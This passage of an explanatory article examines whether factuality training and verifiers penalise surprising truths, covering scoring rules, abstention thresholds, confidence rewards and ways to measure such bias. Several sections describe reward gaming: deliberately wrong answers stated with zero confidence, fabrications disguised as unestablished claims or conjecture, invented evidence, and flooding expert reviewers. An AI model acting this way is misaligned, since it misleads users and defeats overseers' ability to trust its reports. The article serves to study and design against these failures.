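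The sentence about paired experiments raised Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 92%, even though it didn't identify the pairs. So the model could give a biologically unexpected answer once it was told how the experiments were related. Zeevi and colleagues recorded only final answers, so they can't tell whether, without that sentence, the model failed to match the reports or matched them and still gave the biologically expected answer.

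A scientist might reasonably prefer the biologically expected answer, trusting well-established findings over a single extra matching comparison, and Zeevi and colleagues don't treat the best-supported answer as inherently more scientific. But the instructions for these puzzles allowed for only one inconsistent comparison, and the expected answer conflicts with two.

The results have other limits. GPT-5.6 Sol helped write the fictional experiments, and a model proposed the expected directions, but the biology was not independently validated. Zeevi and colleagues also compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides factuality training, so this training may not have contributed to Claude's preference.

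### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

Models also tend to look for evidence that confirms their ideas. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a game from psychology in which the player sees three numbers, guesses the hidden rule they follow, and proposes other triples to learn whether they fit. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 might guess "even numbers that go up by two". If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", trying 8, 10, 12 won't expose the mistake because it fits both rules, but trying 1, 2, 3 will because it fits only the real one.

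The models mostly proposed triples that fit their own guesses. Without extra instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Instructions that encouraged models to consider opposites or alternative rules raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% for the six models that reasoned at length. For the other five, one type of instruction helped slightly and the other made results worse.

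Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to imitate the behavior that the instructions produced. This reduced the bias in a different discovery game and helped the models correct their mistakes in mathematics. The study shows that training can make a model better at testing its own ideas, but it doesn't trace the bias to factuality training.

### Training on experimental results

Training for truth can also improve scientific judgment, as Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They turned published data on drugs, genes and inherited traits into about 96,000 hypotheses, each of which an experiment had directly tested. The model sees up to 16 related results, but not the deciding one, and gives a probability *p* that the experiment supports the hypothesis. If the outcome is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't,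 the reward is:

*reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²*

This reward is a "proper scoring rule": a model earns the highest average reward by stating the true probability. Suppose that 20% of a certain kind of surprising hypothesis are true. Stating 0.2 each time earns 0.84 on average, while stating 0 earns 0.80. If the model could only answer "true" or "false" and was rewarded for being right, it would do best by answering "false" every time, even for the 20% that are true.

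Without such training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave supported hypotheses higher probabilities than unsupported ones about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that they did not score significantly better than a constant guess of 50%. Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, two with the reward above and one with another proper scoring rule. All three beat the constant guess in every field, and the best version gave supported hypotheses higher probabilities than unsupported ones 82% of the time. When a program used the trained model's probabilities to choose the next experiment, that experiment gave about 2.5 times as much information as the one chosen by the best untrained model.

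The untrained models changed their estimates too much in response to each new result. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the puzzle study, because Igoe and colleagues measured reactions to new results in general, not to results that contradict established biology.

These findings count against the idea that any training for truth makes a model worse at science. But the reward came from measurements, while typical factuality rewards depend on documents or stored answers. Also, a model trained on two of the three fields gave reasonably calibrated probabilities in the third but lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half were true, which may not match the rate in ordinary research.

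### Reporting a result that overturns the literature

None of these experiments had a model report a finding that contradicts published work, but the scoring rules suggest that a plain statement of such a finding would be penalized. In the earlier melting-point example, a plain statement of the newly measured value, 95 °C, fails both kinds of document check because the handbook gives 80 °C.

Whether a checker accepts an unexpected result could depend on how the model words it. Suppose a model writes that the laboratory's sample melted at 95 °C, although the handbook gives 80 °C. A careful contradiction-based check should accept this, because the handbook doesn't contradict a statement about what one laboratory measured. A support-based check that searches the web would still reject the new measurement until someone published it, but one that used the laboratory's own records would accept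 it immediately. A developer training a model to write up experiments should therefore have the checker consult the experimental data as well as the literature.

Published papers provide some indirect evidence. Bao and colleagues examined nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science and found that the share of abstracts with no statement of a null result had been falling but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This timing doesn't show that AI caused the rise, which might also reflect the questions researchers chose to study. Simple editing doesn't seem to be responsible, because the proportion of null statements stayed the same when Claude Opus 5.5 polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

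### Proof checkers and the limits of formal proof

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean applies the same rules whether or not a theorem is surprising. It tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so it will reject an incomplete proof even if the theorem is true.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Most complexity theorists had expected this result. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and proved the main result in Lean, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Lean applied the same rules to the expected result and the disproof.

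These discoveries show that models can find important new mathematics under current training. They don't rule out some harm from factuality training, because there is no comparison with the same models trained without it.

A proof checker can also supply the reward in training. If only one of 16 attempts proves a theorem, that attempt gets an advantage of about +3.87 by the formula given earlier, so training strongly reinforces it. But a checker can't reward a proof the model never attempts, and people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

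Most empirical claims can't be checked this way because they don't follow from axioms. Lean could verify a calculation in a paper on a new drug, but not that the researchers measured the right protein or that two experiments are comparable. In the puzzles of Zeevi and colleagues, a simple program could find the best answer once the constraints were explicit, but a proof checker couldn't have confirmed that a model had extracted the right constraints from the text.

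The nearest equivalent for an empirical claim is an experiment, which takes time and money, and its results may still need interpretation. In the drug data that Igoe and colleagues used, for example, a drug counts as changing a gene's activity only if the change passes two chosen cutoffs. Existing experiments can provide rewards for many thousands of hypotheses, but only for those that someone has tested. To reward untested claims, a developer has to rely on documents, experts or other models, all of which mostly reflect what people already believe.

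## Is it reasonable to hold surprising claims to a stricter standard?

It is reasonable to demand more evidence for a surprising claim, because a model's surprising claims are more likely to be false. How much more depends on how much harm a mistake would do. But a stricter standard also means rejecting more true claims, and it doesn't justify ignoring evidence that comes with a claim.

### Why most surprising claims are probably false

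*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning to predict the next word leads models to make up answers about facts that rarely appear in their training text. If 20% of birthdays appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any later training. A model that guesses a person's birthday will usually be wrong, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

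Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, whether or not they are surprising. We give it 1,000 ordinary claims, 90% of them true, and 1,000 surprising claims, 5% of them true.

| 1,000 claims | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one check | 810 | 10 | 99% | 90 |
| Surprising, one check | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
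| Surprising, must pass two independent checks | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% | 9.5 |
| Surprising, must pass three independent checks | 36.5 | 1 | 97% | 13.5 |

After one check, an accepted ordinary claim is almost certainly true, but an accepted surprising claim is probably false. Bayes' rule explains the difference:

*odds that an accepted claim is true = odds before the check × (chance of accepting a true claim / chance of accepting a false one)*

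The fraction in parentheses is 9 for both groups, which raises the odds from 9:1 to 81:1 for ordinary claims but only from 1:19 to 9:19 for surprising ones. Each further independent check multiplies the odds by 9. But independent checks are hard to get, because leading models used as judges often make the same mistakes, as Gupta and Joshi note.

The stricter standard requires three checks and rejects 27% of the surprising truths, whereas the single check for ordinary claims rejects 10% of the true ones. The stricter standard penalizes surprising truths, so whether it is reasonable depends on whether the errors it prevents are worth that loss.

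The 5% is an assumption, since none of the studies described here measured how often a model's surprising claims are true. The real figure probably depends on the model and the subject. In the cybersecurity audit described earlier, the answer key was usually right when most of the models disagreed with it. But in the physics audit, the much stronger GPT-5.6-Sol was seldom at fault when the scorer rejected its answers, though most of those answers would not have surprised a physicist. A less strict standard may therefore be reasonable for stronger models.

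### What a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. To include such differences in the example, suppose each accepted truth adds 1 point. An accepted falsehood might subtract 10 points in medical advice, but only 0.02 in a search for hypotheses, where it wastes just one cheap experiment. The table shows the total for the 1,000 surprising claims, without subtracting anything for the checks.

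| Use | Accept every claim | One check | Three independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | −9,450 | −905 | +27 |
| Hypothesis search | +31 | +43 | +36 |

Three checks are clearly best for the medical advice, but in the hypothesis search they lose more value by rejecting true hypotheses than they save by preventing wasted experiments. A developer who uses the same checker for both will therefore make the model too cautious in the hypothesis search or too careless in the medical advice.

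### Evidence that comes with the claim

A claim with low starting odds needs strong evidence, but strong evidence can make it probable. Suppose a surprising claim is supported by a result that is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:19 to about 53:1, which makes the claim 98% likely to be true. A checker that still rejects the claim because it sounds improbable is making an error.

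A developer can also count the low odds twice by mistake. A language model that judges claims may already lower a claim's score because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. If the developer then sets a higher bar for surprising claims, the factor of 1:19 applies a second time, and the claim in the example would appear only 73% likely to be true.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

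Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine used this kind of grading. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of its answers wrong, yet it scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains more and makes far fewer errors.

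OpenAI proposed telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and scoring its answers like this:

*correct answer: 1; abstention: 0; wrong answer: −t / (1 − t)*

A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to earn:

*p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 90% likely to be right would average 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points by answering. One that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

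Some tests and training methods already penalize errors, with different thresholds. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which sets the threshold at 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score, 54 to 46, because it gives fewer wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) uses the same threshold in a training reward. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer from retrieved documents, deducts 4 points for an error. This sets the threshold at 0.8, though the products aren't told the rule.

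### When the verifier rejects the true answer

The threshold rule treats surprising and ordinary answers alike. A well-calibrated model, whose 90% confidence means that it is right 90% of the time, should give a surprising answer if its confidence exceeds the threshold. But it earns the point only if the verifier recognizes the answer as correct. If the verifier rejects a share *b* of such true answers and accepts no false ones, answering pays only if:

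*p × (1 − b) > t*

If *p* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.75, abstaining is better when the verifier rejects more than one in six of these true answers. Even a model that is certain should abstain if the verifier rejects more than one in four.

The penalty also increases the points lost to each false rejection. If a model correctly gives the muon's half-life but the answer key lists its mean lifetime, the model scores 0 instead of 1 under ordinary grading. With the penalty at a threshold of 0.75, it scores −3, so it loses 4 points rather than 1.

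In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used a threshold score with exact matching against lists of accepted answers. They then had one person review 150 responses. Matching had marked 62 of them wrong, but the reviewer judged 40 of those correct. The sample was chosen to cover different kinds of cases, so this isn't an overall error rate. The reviewer also saw the reference answers and labels proposed by ChatGPT, which could have influenced the verdicts.

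### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points they were so overconfident that they would have scored higher by never answering.

The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1 point, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. Under ordinary grading without a stated rule, the same method lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. The threshold score therefore encourages developers to add this kind of consistency check, which can suppress rare correct answers. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time, two attempts agree on the wrong answer 81% of the time and on the correct one 1% of the time.

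Smaller models may respond to the wording of the prompt instead of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. One model abstained on 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, though it got 32% of those questions right when forced to answer.

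Training on the rule has had limited success. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, varied the threshold during training and stated it in each prompt. The model learned to abstain too often even at a threshold of zero, and its abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold. Terven and colleagues tried several versions of this training on Qwen3-14B but established no consistent benefit from any of the changes. One obstacle they note is that if all the sampled responses to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward in their scheme by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

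Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate program that learned which of the model's answers to show. On TriviaQA, it showed 30.9% of answers instead of 20.2%, and the error rate among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it still scored below a system that never answers. They trained the program on exact-match labels, so it could also have learned to withhold correct answers labeled wrong.

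### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can instead give its answer along with a probability that the answer is correct. Someone using it for medical advice could then ignore anything below 95%, while a scientist looking for ideas could read everything above 5%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models this way. If *correct* is 1 for a match with the stored answer and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the stated confidence, then:

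*reward = correct − (q − correct)²*

The model gets its highest average score, *p*², by stating its true chance of a match, *p*. The table compares this with the other scores. The last column shows a variant, discussed below, that doubles the squared term.

| Chance of being marked correct | Ordinary grading | Threshold of 0.75, if the model answers | Confidence reward | Confidence reward, squared term doubled |
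|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Under the confidence reward, if a model gives an answer only a 20% chance of being correct, answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining, which earns 0. This makes the confidence reward better suited to unexpected truths than a fixed threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues show that averaging a rescaled threshold score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the confidence reward.

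The reward has worked well in tests. Damani and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21 compared with 0.46. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and its confidence on SimpleQA was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was much less accurate.

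Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that if the squared term is weighted too heavily, a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence. With the term doubled, this raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a correct answer is below 50%. When they trained a small model with that reward, its accuracy on the hardest questions in a modified HotpotQA fell to 9.6%, compared with 21.0% for a reward based only on correctness. Some models wrote "Unknown" with zero confidence. A badly weighted reward can therefore remove the low-confidence answers where rare truths are likely to be found.

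Even the correct weight doesn't fix a faulty answer key. The model learns to predict a match with the key, so if it is certain of the muon's half-life but expects the key to agree only 30% of the time, it should state 30% confidence. It would get a higher expected reward by giving the mean lifetime with 70% confidence, because 0.7² is greater than 0.3². *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that this kind of reward favors the single most probable answer. The paper proposes training models to reason about a distribution of answers, which would let them include a less likely one.

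Confidence can also be unreliable on unfamiliar subjects. Moon tried showing an answer only when the model's confidence in it, adjusted using labeled questions, exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the system adjusted on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA scored worse than one that never answered.

### A verdict of "not established"

A verifier can label a claim "not established" when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. This would tell readers that nobody has confirmed the claim, without calling it false. The usual terminology discourages this label. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes a standard classification that calls text an "extrinsic hallucination" if the context can neither verify nor refute it.

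The developer must still decide what reward to give a claim labeled "not established." Suppose a supported claim earns 1 and a contradicted one loses 3. Giving 0 to claims that are not established is fair on average only if three-quarters of them are true. If 5% are true, they would earn an average of −2.8 if judged correctly, which is nearly the full penalty.

A reward of 0 also lets a model hide fabrications. It could replace a false date, which a document might contradict, with a private remark by an unnamed witness, which no document would mention. Contradiction-based rewards have the same weakness. A developer could investigate a random sample of unestablished claims and base the penalty on the share that prove false. This requires evidence that the original check didn't have, which may be slow and expensive to find.

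### Labeled conjecture

A model could also label its conjectures and be penalized less for a wrong conjecture than for a wrong assertion. Wu, Liu and colleagues do something similar by highlighting uncertain steps in a solution instead of deleting them. They had no labels for individual steps, so they used the correctness of the final answer to train the model's confidence in each step.

Labels are easy to abuse. If conjectures are penalized only lightly, a model can label its fabrications as conjecture, and readers may remember the claim but forget the label. A model can also add many conjectures to raise its reward. If a confidence reward is summed over claims, 100 conjectures that are each 5% likely earn as much on average as one claim that is 50% likely. The answer could be useless even if every stated probability is accurate, as in OpenAI's example of a model responding that it is "1/365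 certain" of someone's birthday.

A small penalty for each conjecture would discourage models from padding their answers with guesses, and regular checks could show whether conjectures labeled 20% likely are true about 20% of the time. But the penalty would also discourage some good unlikely ideas, so it should be lower for a hypothesis search than for medical advice. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should say so with full confidence or offer a speculative answer with almost no confidence.

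### Judging the evidence supplied

A verifier could check the derivation, data or program that comes with a claim, rather than whether the claim sounds right. This is the most direct way to judge surprising but true claims fairly, but a model can also fabricate evidence by inventing a measurement, citing a paper that doesn't exist, or writing a persuasive proof with a hidden error. OpenAI warns that language models used as graders may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

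Fabrication can make convincing evidence a much weaker sign that a surprising claim is true. Suppose 5% of surprising claims are true, and convincing evidence accompanies 90% of the true ones and 0.1% of the false ones. A claim with convincing evidence is then 98% likely to be true. If the model learns to produce equally convincing evidence for 30% of its false claims, that probability falls to 14%.

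The verifier therefore needs evidence that the model can't alter, such as a program it can run itself or records taken directly from a laboratory instrument. Checking such evidence takes more work than reading an explanation, and many true claims have none. A model trained this way might avoid making those claims, even when there are good informal reasons to believe them.

### Sending disagreements to experts

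A developer can limit the cost of expert review by using it only when two checkers disagree. Two independent checkers of the kind described earlier would disagree on 180 of the 1,000 surprising claims, and 9 of those 180 would be true. That is still only 5%, because a disagreement between equally accurate checkers is no evidence either way. Experts would therefore have to review 20 claims for each true one they recovered.

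A model could exploit this by submitting so many plausible fabrications that the experts had little time for each one. If the experts' verdicts were used as rewards, the model could also learn which falsehoods they tend to believe. Limiting the number of claims would help. So would having experts judge claims without seeing the model's argument, but they might then miss a sound argument for an unfamiliar result.

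Experts also never see the true claims that both checkers reject, so they can't correct those errors. If the checkers are independent, this happens to 1% of true claims. If the second checker always makes the same mistakes as the first, it happens to 10%, and the checkers never disagree. Experts could find some of these errors by reviewing a random sample of the claims that both checkers reject, but at the assumed rates only about one in 170 of the sampled claims would be true.

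## How can a penalty on surprising truths be measured?

Researchers could compare a verifier's verdicts on surprising and ordinary claims, then check whether training on those verdicts makes a model state fewer surprising truths. None of the studies described here ran the whole test. Yue and Vance (2026) came closest in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They measured how training changes a model's willingness to answer a kind of question that its judge doubts, though the correct answers were not especially surprising.

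### Four groups of claims

The test needs true and false examples of both surprising and ordinary claims. A well-known study of daycare centers in Israel found that fining parents for late pickups made lateness more common. Reversing this surprising finding gives a falsehood that sounds ordinary. An expected finding, such as that cigarette taxes reduce smoking, gives an ordinary truth, and reversing it gives a surprising falsehood.

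| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | The fines increased lateness | Higher cigarette taxes increase smoking |
| Ordinary | Higher cigarette taxes reduce smoking | The fines reduced lateness |

Each claim and its reversal have the same subject and almost the same wording. Researchers would also have to match the surprising truths with the ordinary ones on difficulty, format, length and amount of evidence supplied. Otherwise, a verifier that struggles with technical claims could seem to reject claims because they are surprising.

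Some studies have used part of this design. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares 14 models on short logical arguments. Twelve did better when the logic matched intuition than when it conflicted. The difference was 47 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conflicting cases include both valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments for believable ones, so their combined score doesn't separate false rejections from false acceptances.

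*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) sorts policy findings by how intuitive they are. Models got the daycare case right only 39% of the time, compared with 69% across all cases that required choosing a direction. These figures measure how models answer, so they don't show how a verifier treats a correct answer.

### Deciding what counts as surprising

Researchers should label the surprising claims before they see the verifier's verdicts, or they may be tempted to label whatever it rejected as surprising.

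Expert forecasts come closest to the everyday meaning of "surprising". Before anyone knows a result, specialists estimate how likely each outcome is, and the result is surprising if they confidently expected a different one. A wrong forecast isn't enough by itself. Experts were right only about 20% of the time on the 405 tasks in *SciPredict* (2026), all drawn from recent natural science experiments, but many of them may have had no strong expectation about the result.

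An easier way to define how surprising a statement is would be to count how often the things it mentions appear together in documents. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) audited 700 sentences, grouped by this count in a large body of text. Only 24% of the sentences were correct when the things they mention never appeared together, compared with 81% when those things appeared together at least 20 times.

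A third definition uses the model's own answers. Researchers could sample 32 answers to a question and call a correct answer surprising if it appears only once or twice. For longer texts, they could use perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated it for more than two million papers published after the models' training data ended. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists called surprising had higher perplexity on average than those it called unsurprising. But perplexity is calculated over a whole abstract, so it may be high because an expected result is described in unusual terms.

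Some of these definitions can make the test circular. A support-based check rejects undocumented claims by design, so if "surprising" means undocumented, the check will reject surprising truths more often regardless of their content. The same happens when a detector that penalizes rare answers is tested on truths chosen for their rarity. Expert forecasts avoid this problem, so they should be the main definition of surprise. Testing the other definitions as well would show whether the result depends on the kind of surprise.

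### Three quantities

The *rejection gap* shows whether a verifier treats surprising truths worse:

*rejection gap = false rejection rate for surprising truths − false rejection rate for ordinary truths*

A gap may be justified, because surprising claims are more often false. To find out, researchers need to know how well the verifier tells true from false among surprising claims alone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, measures this ability as

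*d′ = z(share of surprising truths accepted) − z(share of surprising falsehoods accepted)*

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of 0 means that the verifier can't tell the two apart. Suppose two verifiers each reject 10% of ordinary truths and 30% of surprising ones, for a rejection gap of 20 points.

| Verifier | Surprising truths accepted | Surprising falsehoods accepted | *d′* |
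|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 2% | 2.58 |
| Blind | 70% | 60% | 0.27 |

The cautious verifier is good at telling true surprises from false ones but accepts a surprising claim only with strong evidence, so a developer could lower its cutoff for a hypothesis search. Changing the cutoff wouldn't help the blind verifier much, because its scores barely depend on whether a surprising claim is true.

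This separation of strictness from ability works only approximately for language models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes meant to make models more or less willing to give a particular verdict mainly moved the cutoff, but they also changed *d′* by 0.14 on average. That side effect could explain a difference of 0.1, but the difference between 2.58 and 0.27 is far too large. Five of six model families also gave too little weight to a stated base rate before post-training and too much after it. A verifier told that few surprising claims are true might therefore become stricter than that fact warrants.

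The *training effect* shows whether the verdicts change the model's behavior. If *S* is how often the model correctly answers questions with surprising answers and *O* is the same rate for ordinary answers, then:

*training effect = (S after − S before) − (O after − O before)*

If *S* falls 15 points, from 40% to 25%, and *O* falls 5 points, from 80% to 75%, the training effect is −10 points. Researchers should also report the two changes separately, because training that made a model refuse more often could do great harm and still have a training effect of zero if it lowered *S* and *O* by the same number of points. They should report relative changes too, since a fall in *S* from 4% to 2% is only two points but removes half of the surprising answers.

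*I-CALM* (2026) comes close to this calculation for rare and common facts, though it changes the prompt instead of training the model. Adding what the paper calls normative guidance to the prompt reduced the share of its correct answers that GPT-5 mini showed by 13.0 points on rare facts and 8.6 points on common ones, a difference of −4.4 points. The model also withheld more of its wrong answers on rare facts. An earlier change to the stated rewards had reduced the correct answers shown by almost the same amount in both groups.

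None of the studies described here reports the rejection gap or *d′* for surprising claims as defined above. Valjakka and colleagues have suitable labels for the rejection gap, from people who checked whether the answers were true, but didn't sort the answers by surprise.

### How many claims are enough?

Suppose a verifier falsely rejects 30% of surprising truths and 20% of ordinary ones. A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of true claims needed in each group is:

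*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290*

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If the groups of false claims are as large as the groups of true claims, the test needs about 1,160 claims in total. Detecting a difference between 25% and 20% would take about 1,090 true claims per group.

Finding enough surprising truths is harder than the formula suggests. If one in twenty of the 499 correct answers in the study by Valjakka and colleagues were surprising, there would be only about 25. Related claims also provide less information than independent ones. If a study takes ten claims from each paper and the verdicts within a paper have a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 550 claims per group instead of 290.

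Measuring the training effect takes a larger sample because the effect combines four rates. Detecting the 10-point effect in the example would take about 610 questions per group with different questions before and after training, and usually fewer with the same questions. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because adding questions can't show how much the result varies between training runs.

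### Where could the claims come from?

Corrected benchmarks are the quickest source of test items. Zhai and colleagues recorded whether they changed a question, its answer or its worked solution, so a researcher can pick out items where the question stayed the same but the answer changed. In these items, the original writer expected the old, false answer rather than the new, true one. But many of the new answers would surprise nobody else. Models also helped with the review, which may have biased the new answers, and the unresolved items may include some of the most surprising truths.

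Medicine provides test cases in which new findings reversed earlier advice. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) identifies 512 questions, out of about 16,500, whose answers changed, and scores models against both the old and the new answers. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines. Many are unsuitable because they only add advice or adjust a dose. The most useful are replacements, where new guidance contradicts the old.

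Zeng and colleagues gave models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for a current recommendation. Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of the replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%. The study tests how models write advice, not whether a verifier rejects the new advice, but researchers could test that by having a verifier judge both versions. Guidelines record what experts currently recommend, so the new advice may also change.

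Machine-checked mathematics gives the most certain labels. When Lean confirms a proof, it establishes that the theorem is true and its negation is false. A proof of the widely expected VP ≠ VNP, for example, would supply an unsurprising truth and a surprising falsehood. The verifier under test must not have access to Lean or the published proof, and the mathematicians' forecasts used to measure surprise would have to predate the proof. Results from mathematics also might not apply to verifiers that judge medical or historical claims.

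### Contamination and hindsight

A verifier may accept a surprising truth because its training data included the eventual outcome. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of a 20-billion-parameter model on five episodes, three from the history of science and two invented. The model had to identify which of two candidates reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with disguised ones, compared with 50% for guessing. On quasicrystals, which the chemist Linus Pauling refused to accept, disguising the names lowered its accuracy from 100% to 50%.

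Memory may not explain the whole difference. Disguising the names also lowered accuracy from 83% to 25% on the two invented episodes, which the model can't have read about. The names may have carried other useful clues, so disguising a claim can make it harder to judge for reasons unrelated to contamination.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem, because its forecasts may still benefit from later facts that it avoids mentioning (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026). Search engines' date filters can also let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that Google's date filter returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of about 390 forecasting questions, and a page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. A verifier that uses documents should therefore search a collection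 saved before the discovery.

Researchers could also use a model trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text ends in 1930, and proposes testing whether it can arrive at later ideas, such as those in Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Researchers could instead ask such a model to judge those ideas. The result might not apply to modern verifiers, which are usually larger and trained on very different text.

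Hindsight also affects which claims enter the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that choosing questions with knowledge of the outcome can reveal the answer. If every item is a famous reversal, a verifier can score perfectly by always rejecting the old consensus. It would also accept the many surprising claims that turned out to be wrong, but the test would miss these errors because it leaves those claims out.

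The best remedy is to select surprising claims when they first appear and follow all of them, including those that fail. Zhang and Evans found that papers with the highest perplexity were unusually common among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work, so a sample of them should contain successes and failures. Following the claims could take years and would still miss surprising truths that nobody confirms, which are the ones a verifier is most likely to reject.

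### Finding suspicious keys with item response theory

Researchers can look for false rejections in existing test results by finding questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. For *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel did this with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their four-parameter model gives the probability that a model's answer matches the key:

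*P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))*

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The match rate is *c* for very weak models and *d* for very strong ones, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a four-option question has *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25. If the key is right (*d* = 1), a weak model with an ability of −1 matches it 34% of the time and a strong model with an ability of 1 matches it 91% of the time. If the key is wrong (*d* = 0), the weak model matches it 22% of the time and the strong model only 3%.

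Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from items that fit the general ranking. They then fitted every item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if 0 explained the results better. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabeled.

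These percentages rely mostly on the judgments of GPT-5.4, which was given other models' arguments for and against each answer key. Human reviewers of the top-ranked items found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a key when the question had no single best answer. The method also needs many models, since the share of true errors among its top 100 items fell from 98% with the full panel to 71% with seven models. A much simpler rule, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the key, was nearly as accurate on the full panel, with 91.5% of its top 200 items mislabeled.

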